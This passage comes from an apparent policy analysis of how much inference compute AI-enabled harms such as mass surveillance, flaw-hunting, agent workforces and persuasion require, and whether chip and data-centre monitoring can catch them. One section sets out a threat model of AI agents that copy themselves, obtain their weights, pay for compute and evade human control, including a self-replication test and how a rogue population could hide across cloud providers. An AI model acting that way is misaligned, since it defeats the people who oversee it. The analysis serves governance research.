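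An error of 26 kilometres is small enough to identify a user's city, but not their house. But at least one of the six models tested placed 8 per cent of the users within a kilometre of home, mostly because those users had mentioned a street, a venue or a student hall. That rate is poor for an agency looking for one person, but if it held across 100 million people, the agency could locate 8 million homes to within a kilometre.

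This result might not hold, because the invented posts were not fully realistic and the old tweets came mostly from American cities that models know well. Both open-weight models are also large, so the small filter models in the estimate above would probably do worse. Still, the gap between open and closed models on these tasks is narrow enough that a government would lose little performance by running an open model itself.

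### A workforce of 100,000 agents

A group of 100,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens per second around the clock, would write 5 million tokens per second. At the reference rate of 2,000 tokens per second per accelerator, that takes 2,500 accelerators, which would draw 2.5 megawatts and cost $120,000 a day to rent at $2 an hour each. Ten such agents would need a quarter of one accelerator.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also count an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Such an agent works 168 hours a week, so 100,000 of them supply as many hours as 420,000 full-time employees. Counting hours overstates what agents accomplish, since they make mistakes and repeat each other's work, but even a tenth of that would equal the workforce of a very large organisation.

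The number of accelerators varies a great deal with the model and with how much each agent has to keep in view:

| Conditions | Accelerators | Power at 1 kilowatt each |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate of 2,000 tokens per second | 2,500 | 2.5 megawatts |
| Kimi K2.6 on B200s, measured | about 13,200 | 13 megawatts |
| Kimi K2.6 in racks, modelled, 8,000 tokens read per 1,000 written | about 900 | 0.9 megawatts |
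| The same, 25,000 tokens read | about 3,000 | 3 megawatts |
| The same, 128,000 tokens read | about 36,000 | 36 megawatts |

The last row probably overstates the computing power needed, because it is based on the chips processing all 128,000 tokens afresh for each reply. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that more than 95 per cent of the input in long agent sessions can come from stored results. Fetching those results still takes time, so long histories need more chip time, but less than 40 times as much.

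Most of these figures fall between 1 and 13 megawatts, around the size where outsiders start to have a chance of recognising a data centre. The population would use a tiny share of the world's computing power. Li and Bye estimate from memory-chip production that the hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents, 19,000 times this population, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fairly cheap open-weight model.

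### Agents that keep themselves running

The operator of such a workforce might itself be an AI system. One that could copy itself, pay for its own computing and avoid being switched off could in principle grow into a population that nobody controls. AISI identifies four abilities it would need: obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new machines, getting the money or computing to run more copies, and keeping its access while evading human control.

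With a closed model, the first step means stealing the weights from a well-defended company. With an open-weight model, it's a download.

The research group Palisade has tested the second step. According to the website Live in the Future, Palisade told agents to break into other machines and copy themselves there. Palisade then used a simulator to extrapolate from the results and estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could produce 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade calls this an upper bound and not a forecast. The target machines all had suitable GPUs and no system to block intruders, and no agent tried to copy itself without being told to. The hardware floor would also limit a real population, since servers that can hold a trillion-parameter model are scarcer than gaming computers and usually have someone looking after them.

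The third step depends on whether the agents can earn enough to pay their rent. At $1.20 a day each, 100,000 agents would have to bring in about $44 million a year. Criminals took slightly more than that from Ubiquiti in a single fraud in 2015, so the sum is not absurd. But the agents would have to keep earning it while banks froze their accounts and other fraudsters competed for the same victims.

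Longer reasoning would make large populations of agents harder to run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a model needs a hundred times as much inference for each task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Chips that could run 100,000 quick agents would then support only 1,000 slow ones. This is one of the few ways in which progress through longer reasoning makes open weights less dangerous.

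If a population of agents did become established, measuring its computing would be a poor way to find it, and its victims would probably notice something first. The 2,500 accelerators could be spread across 313 rented servers at dozens of cloud companies, each of which would see a few small customers who paid on time. Identity checks would be more of an obstacle because an AI has no identity documents of its own, although it could use a stolen identity or a willing human.

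### AI research without permission

Developing AI is legal almost everywhere, so research on it is "unauthorised" only if it breaks a company's rules or an agreement between states, such as the halt MIRI proposes. Large numbers of agents matter to such research because they could replace scarce researchers.

A small effort with a thousand research agents, each writing 50 tokens per second, needs only 25 accelerators to run the agents. Their experiments also need chips, and may well need more than the agents do. MIRI's draft would require registration above 16 H100s, so it would apply even to this group, but someone would have to find the group to enforce it.

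An effort on the scale that worries forecasters would need a site too large to hide. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario for how AI might develop, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million AI research agents, each thinking at 500 words per second. Together they would generate about 670 million tokens per second, which at the reference rate would take more than 330,000 accelerators and 330 megawatts. Serving each agent that fast on ordinary chips would take even more.

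However, the company would not need to hide it. In the same forecast, the million researchers use 6 per cent of the company's computing, in data centres that are already publicly known. An outsider who measured the data centres' electricity use would see no change if the company moved that share from serving customers to research it had promised not to do.

The pattern of computing would not reliably reveal it either. Forethought describes a method in which developers have a model reason at length to produce better answers than it normally would, then train a new model to give those answers directly. Repeating these two steps produced AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, so a monitor looking for one long training run might see a lot of inference, interrupted by short periods of training.

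People inside the company can see more, but they could miss it too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents might set up an unauthorised deployment on a developer's own servers, either because their goals differ from the company's or because a rogue employee told them to. It would resemble the hijacked servers that hackers use, except that it would run among hundreds of thousands of accelerators already doing similar work. The company could catch it by accounting for every chip-hour and matching each job to a person who approved it, which only the owner of the machines can do.

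### When the operator is the authority

At about $30,000 each, 2,500 H100s cost $75 million. A rich criminal group could conceivably pay that, but most buyers on this scale are states or large companies, which have lawful uses for the hardware. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI laboratories, so it is not unusual for a bank, a telephone company or a ministry to have a large cluster. A telephone company may already use models to detect spam in its customers' messages, and detecting dissent would take similar hardware and the same data.

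The usual observers are of little use when the operator is a state, because a cloud company that reported a large customer, or a utility that reported a strange load, would be reporting to the government that ran the cluster. In a democracy, a court or parliamentary committee might still ask questions, but the designer of the platform in Mali built it to avoid the court.

Chips are also unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. This would limit a smaller country that wanted tens of thousands of accelerators, but it would hardly affect one that wanted a few hundred.

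### What foreign governments and inspectors could learn

Foreign governments can roughly estimate how much computing power a country has from customs records, which show legal imports and sometimes illegal ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, or 40 times as many as the population of agents above needs. Trade data can therefore reveal a large illegal flow, but an agency could equip a surveillance centre with a small part of it without changing the total much.

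Outsiders can also study individual sites. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate where large data centres are, how much power they have and when they were built. Its *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that identifies the make of its chips. Such studies help in comparing countries, but they can't show whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to read citizens' messages.

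If the state let inspectors into the building, they could count the chips and probably tell training from inference. To recognise surveillance, they would have to look at where the data came from, because a direct feed from every mobile network in the country would be hard to justify on other grounds. But the inspections in MIRI's draft are meant to find forbidden training, and few states would let foreigners examine their intelligence services' data. A state could also keep 300 accelerators at an undeclared site.

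Outsiders have learned the purpose of these systems mostly from people and documents. Security services buy from contractors, who have to describe what they are selling. One of the Chinese operators that Anthropic banned was using Claude to write tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories found a brochure from S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor, among leaked files from the Colombian military. It described a system for profiling people on social media and infiltrating their private groups. Three years later, Anthropic caught an account building a system that closely matched it.

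## Whether the line between small and large harms will last

Some people take comfort from the few harms that need thousands of accelerators. They argue that publishing a model's weights is less dangerous than it sounds, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone the hardware to run it on a large scale. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm someone can do grows with the amount of inference they can run.
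2. Doing great harm takes so much inference that it needs many accelerators.
3. Outsiders can notice that many accelerators.
4. Once they notice, somebody can act in time to prevent the harm.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case for controlling chips. They want governments to track high-end AI chips, keep them away from rogue actors and use satellites to look for undeclared data centres. They seem to assume that major states will build or steal the best models anyway, in which case an actor's strength would depend mainly on how much inference it can run. The same reasoning applies to open weights, because access to chips still varies when everyone has the model.

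Besides controlling chips, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to withhold the weights of dangerous models. They warn that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier to cause a catastrophe. An AI virologist that answers one person's questions needs only one gaming card, so controlling chips does almost nothing to restrict it once its weights are public.

### Does more inference always do more harm?

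Puri disputes the first premise, arguing that scale doesn't always translate into impact. One example is the Brexit botnet, which posted fewer than 100,000 messages but which some people think influenced the referendum. The other is an attacker who designs a deadly pathogen with very little computing. The pathogen example is stronger, because the botnet may have had only a small effect. Researchers found that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which has been studied much more, had no effect on opinions or turnout.

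The more steeply a harm rises with inference, the more a limit on computing would reduce it. Suppose a government cut everyone's computing by nine-tenths. The heaviest user in the Active Site biology trial would need about 100 hours on a slowed-down gaming card instead of 10, which still fits easily into eight weeks. A hacking agent would lose more, with its success rate falling from 30 per cent to about 12 per cent in the UK AI Security Institute's example. A government reading everyone's messages would lose the most, because it could read the messages of only about a tenth as many people. But it could cover the whole population again, though less accurately, by putting a small filter model in front of the large one.

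Puri concedes that scale clearly makes some threats more severe, such as automated drone swarms and mass surveillance. Puri thinks rules based on computing power would help against these.

That is less clear for drones. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "edge AI", which means running models on the device that collects the data. It can keep working when an enemy jams the communications links, and it lets drones in a swarm coordinate. A swarm of 1,000 drones could therefore spread its computing across 1,000 small chips, with no data centre to detect. The harm would still grow with the number of drones, so orders for drones and their parts would probably be a better warning than orders for accelerators.

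### How quickly a large job shrinks

The second premise may be true today and false in a few years, because the same job needs fewer accelerators each year. Developers get the same ability out of smaller models, and chips and software improve. If the number of accelerators falls by the same factor every year, then:

accelerators needed after t years = accelerators needed now ÷ (yearly factor)^t

A job that takes 1,000 accelerators now will fit on one in about 6.3 years if the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, or in 3 years if it falls by a factor of ten.

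The evidence for a factor of ten comes from Puri, who collected the test results of more than 5,000 open models. For each date, Puri took the models that had reached a given average score and recorded the size of one near the small end of the range. The size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the list scored 52 per cent, so this result describes how fast small models reach middling ability. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests.

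Prices suggest a slower rate. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023 and about a fifteenth as much for the comparable GPT-4.1 roughly two years later. Prices are an indirect measure of computing, because competition also pushes them down. They fell much faster for some tasks than for others.

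Both sets of figures stop in the first half of 2025, and the rate may have changed since. More recently, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A given amount of raw computing could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, before counting any gains from smaller models. Threefold a year seems a reasonable cautious estimate of the rate. Tenfold is possible for some tasks but would be hard to sustain.

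A job also becomes hard to notice well before it fits on one accelerator. A site with 100 H100s already looks much like millions of ordinary commercial premises, so the table gives the time to reach that size as well:

| Job | Accelerators now | Years until 100 are enough, at threefold | At tenfold | Years until one is enough, at threefold | At tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 tokens a day about each of 100 million people | 1,290 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
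| Searching 10,000 programs for flaws in a month, 100 attempts each | 2,150 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Running 100,000 agents | 2,500 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Sending ten million people a personal video every day, at the slower speed | 208,000 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Running a million fast AI researchers | 330,000 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 11.6 | 5.5 |

At the cautious rate, the first three jobs would, within about three years, need no more computing power than an ordinary business uses. The other two would take more than twice as long to reach that point.

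The table assumes that the job stays the same and that the operator is content with today's quality. A spy agency that wanted each year's best model to read the messages would save much less. The rates also come from text models, and video models may improve faster or slower. Progress could also slow for the simplest tasks, because a filter with a billion parameters is already small and one with a million might be useless.

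### Picking out one cluster among many

Even a job that kept using the same amount of computing power would become harder to detect. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the total would grow twelvefold in three years, and the job's share of it would fall to a twelfth of what it is now.

Some of this growth goes into faster chips and larger sites, so the number of clusters won't necessarily rise twelvefold. But if lawful clusters did multiply that fast, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them would go from 1,000 false alarms to 12,000 in the invented example of 100,000 clusters. Investigators could limit the false alarms by checking only the largest clusters, but harmful jobs are getting smaller, so more of them would fall below any cutoff the investigators chose.

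The computing is also likely to become more spread out. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one huge data centre. More companies can supply it, which would make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls less effective. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that regulators could follow AI developers by tracking their chips and energy while only a few were building ever-larger models, but that this becomes harder as more companies find other ways to improve AI.

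Some of the supply is outside data centres. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) estimates that the idle AI chips in American laptops and other local devices could add 30 to 40 per cent to the country's AI capacity. It proposes a lawful system that shares work between these devices and the cloud. A criminal would have to hijack the devices, and most of them could hold only a small model. But small models are enough to write scam messages and filter text, and criminals already hijack home computers in large numbers for other purposes.

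### Acting in time

The fourth premise depends on attribution, and self-hosting removes the most useful evidence for it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think cloud companies could in principle detect misuse that benefits from a lot of inference, such as searching code for flaws, by watching for unusual patterns of inference. But they are unsure whether such use is unusual enough for a cloud company to notice, or whether it would remain so.

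They find combining several signals more promising. If an automated classifier flagged dangerous content and the same customer's computing use suddenly rose, the company might have grounds to inspect particular logs. It could leave the customer alone if a verified line of business explained the activity. This approach would suit a hosted model, where the classifier can read the text. Applying it to customers who rent bare hardware and run their own model might require advances in confidential computing, and Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

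Even if countries updated their registers of large clusters every 90 days, as MIRI's draft requires, a renter could start and finish a 30-day search for software flaws between two updates, and would still know about the flaws after returning the machines. Late discovery matters less for mass surveillance or a large population of agents, because both need the hardware to keep running. Switching off the hardware would stop the harm for a while, but the operator would still have the weights and could start again elsewhere.

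### If good answers need much more inference

The trends so far weaken the case for relying on scarce computing, but Ord describes one that could strengthen it. Developers may stop getting much better results from larger training runs and instead have models reason for longer before answering. Someone who downloads the weights would then avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for the computing used in reasoning. If that is expensive enough, few people could afford to run the model well on a large scale.

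Ord first argued this in an essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which suggests that open-weight models could become much less valuable to their users and also less dangerous. In a later report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord says only that heavy inference would "somewhat" reduce these models' benefits and risks. Ord also notes an important exception there. Someone who needs strong performance on just a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon, can run a lot of inference on each, so more models would be good enough for that purpose.

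Suppose every answer took 10,000 times as much inference as it does now. An answer of 1,000 tokens would become one of 10 million, which a gaming card could produce in 69 hours at the reference speed. Someone with one important question could wait three days. But an operation that now needs 58 accelerators to hold ten million conversations a day would need 580,000. Ord's trend would therefore make mass persuasion, large populations of agents and careful reading of everyone's messages much easier to detect, while weapons advice could stay on a home computer.

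Ord's original essay gives a rule of thumb for how much the extra inference would improve a model:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times as much inference is four orders of magnitude more. With that increase, a model trained with 10^24 operations would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations, a thousand times as many.

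In practice the gain may be much smaller, because many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help. Ord thinks extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. It may therefore help more with hacking than with biology, since an agent can often test an attack on its own copy of a program, but advice on making a pathogen mostly has to be tested in a laboratory.

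In Ord's scenario, trained models also stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve only slowly. Developers have released much stronger models since then. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning, but anyone with the hardware can now run an open-weight model well beyond GPT-5 without multiplying its inference compute by thousands.

Goemans and colleagues see inference scaling as a reason to worry more about open weights, because it can help weaker models catch up. In one of their examples, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, through a new method of using extra inference. In another, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

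These examples don't contradict Ord's argument, because small amounts of extra inference help people with little hardware, while very large amounts favour those who own data centres. Using 2.5 times as many tokens would turn a ten-hour job on a gaming card into a 25-hour one, which would deter hardly anyone. Using 100 times as many would matter a great deal to someone running 100,000 agents.

### Gains from software and private data

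Improving the software around a model, including its tools, its instructions and the way it divides work among agents, can also make the model more dangerous, even if its weights and the time it spends reasoning stay the same. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of improvement "systems gain". Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 became the first agent based on a language model to find a zero-day.

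Systems gain, the improvement that comes from the software around a model, mostly reduces the computing power that hacking needs. This software costs much less to build than a model costs to train, and anyone can copy a good design. If it helps an agent abandon hopeless attempts sooner, the same result takes fewer tokens. It could also lead attackers to run many more agents, though the attack would not require them to.

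"Asset gain" comes from combining a model with something few people have, such as secret information about software flaws or unpublished data on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. A state that gave secret data to a self-hosted model could learn far more from a few questions than an ordinary user could, without using more computing power. Few organisations hold such data, so asset gain affects state weapons programmes and espionage much more than ordinary crime.

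One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as publicly available models improve, even if only frontier models have the most extreme abilities. That reply is convincing for attacks on poorly defended companies, but weaker for targets like the Chrome flaws that Kimi K3 never fully exploited.

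### Why the largest owners keep a lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given ability. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets more ability for the same money, including those who spend the most. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which a student could afford. But a large company could use the same improvements to build something nobody had built before.

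Their model covers training, and they assume that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Open weights break that assumption, because a developer that publishes a model makes its abilities available to everyone at once. Both effects still apply to running a model. If efficiency triples in a year, someone with one accelerator can do what used to take three. A state with 2,500 accelerators can run 300,000 agents instead of 100,000, or the same number with a much better model.

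The line between small and large harms moves but does not disappear. A system for reading messages nationwide, which needs a large cluster today, may fit in a basement in a few years. By then, a large data centre might be analysing everyone's video as well. Someone who watches only large clusters would keep finding the newest and most demanding uses but would miss more and more of the older ones.

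The lead matters less where useful performance has a ceiling. If a cloned voice already fools the victim's family, a better one adds little, and a fraudster with one graphics card can do about as well as one with a thousand. Pilz and colleagues contrast this with zero-sum competition, in which even a small advantage over an opponent can matter a lot. Hacking a well-defended network is partly zero-sum because the defenders are improving too, and so is mass persuasion because campaigns compete for the same people's attention. In such contests, those with the most computing power may keep an advantage even when everyone has a good model.

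### Do defenders gain as much?

Companies and governments with large clusters can also use them for defence, and they may have better models than their attackers. Pilz and colleagues think this defence could work even after the models stop improving, because those with large clusters could run more copies or run them faster.

Having better models and more computing power seems most likely to help defenders against hacking. A software company can search its own code with a newer model and more accelerators than most attackers have, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. But many organisations don't install fixes. Puri notes that companies often lack the money and skilled staff for good defences. Pilz and colleagues add that automated defences may need legal permission to act on sensitive networks.

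Biology is less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein-prediction model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Puri makes a similar point about vaccines, which have to be manufactured and delivered to a whole population. More inference might shorten the design stage, but it can't do much to speed up manufacturing and delivery.

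Defenders have only months to prepare before a new ability reaches open models. A software maker can fix many flaws in that time if it gets early access to the best closed model. A country could hardly pass a law on DNA orders, let alone develop and stockpile a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues therefore want leading developers to tell governments about dangerous abilities early, and to be cautious about publishing weights.

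Automated systems could warn people about scams or covert persuasion, but Pilz and colleagues point out that this may involve monitoring private communications. Such a system would need much the same access to messages as mass surveillance does, and a government could later use it for surveillance. Running the warning software on people's own phones would avoid collecting the messages in one place, and this gets easier each year as models shrink.
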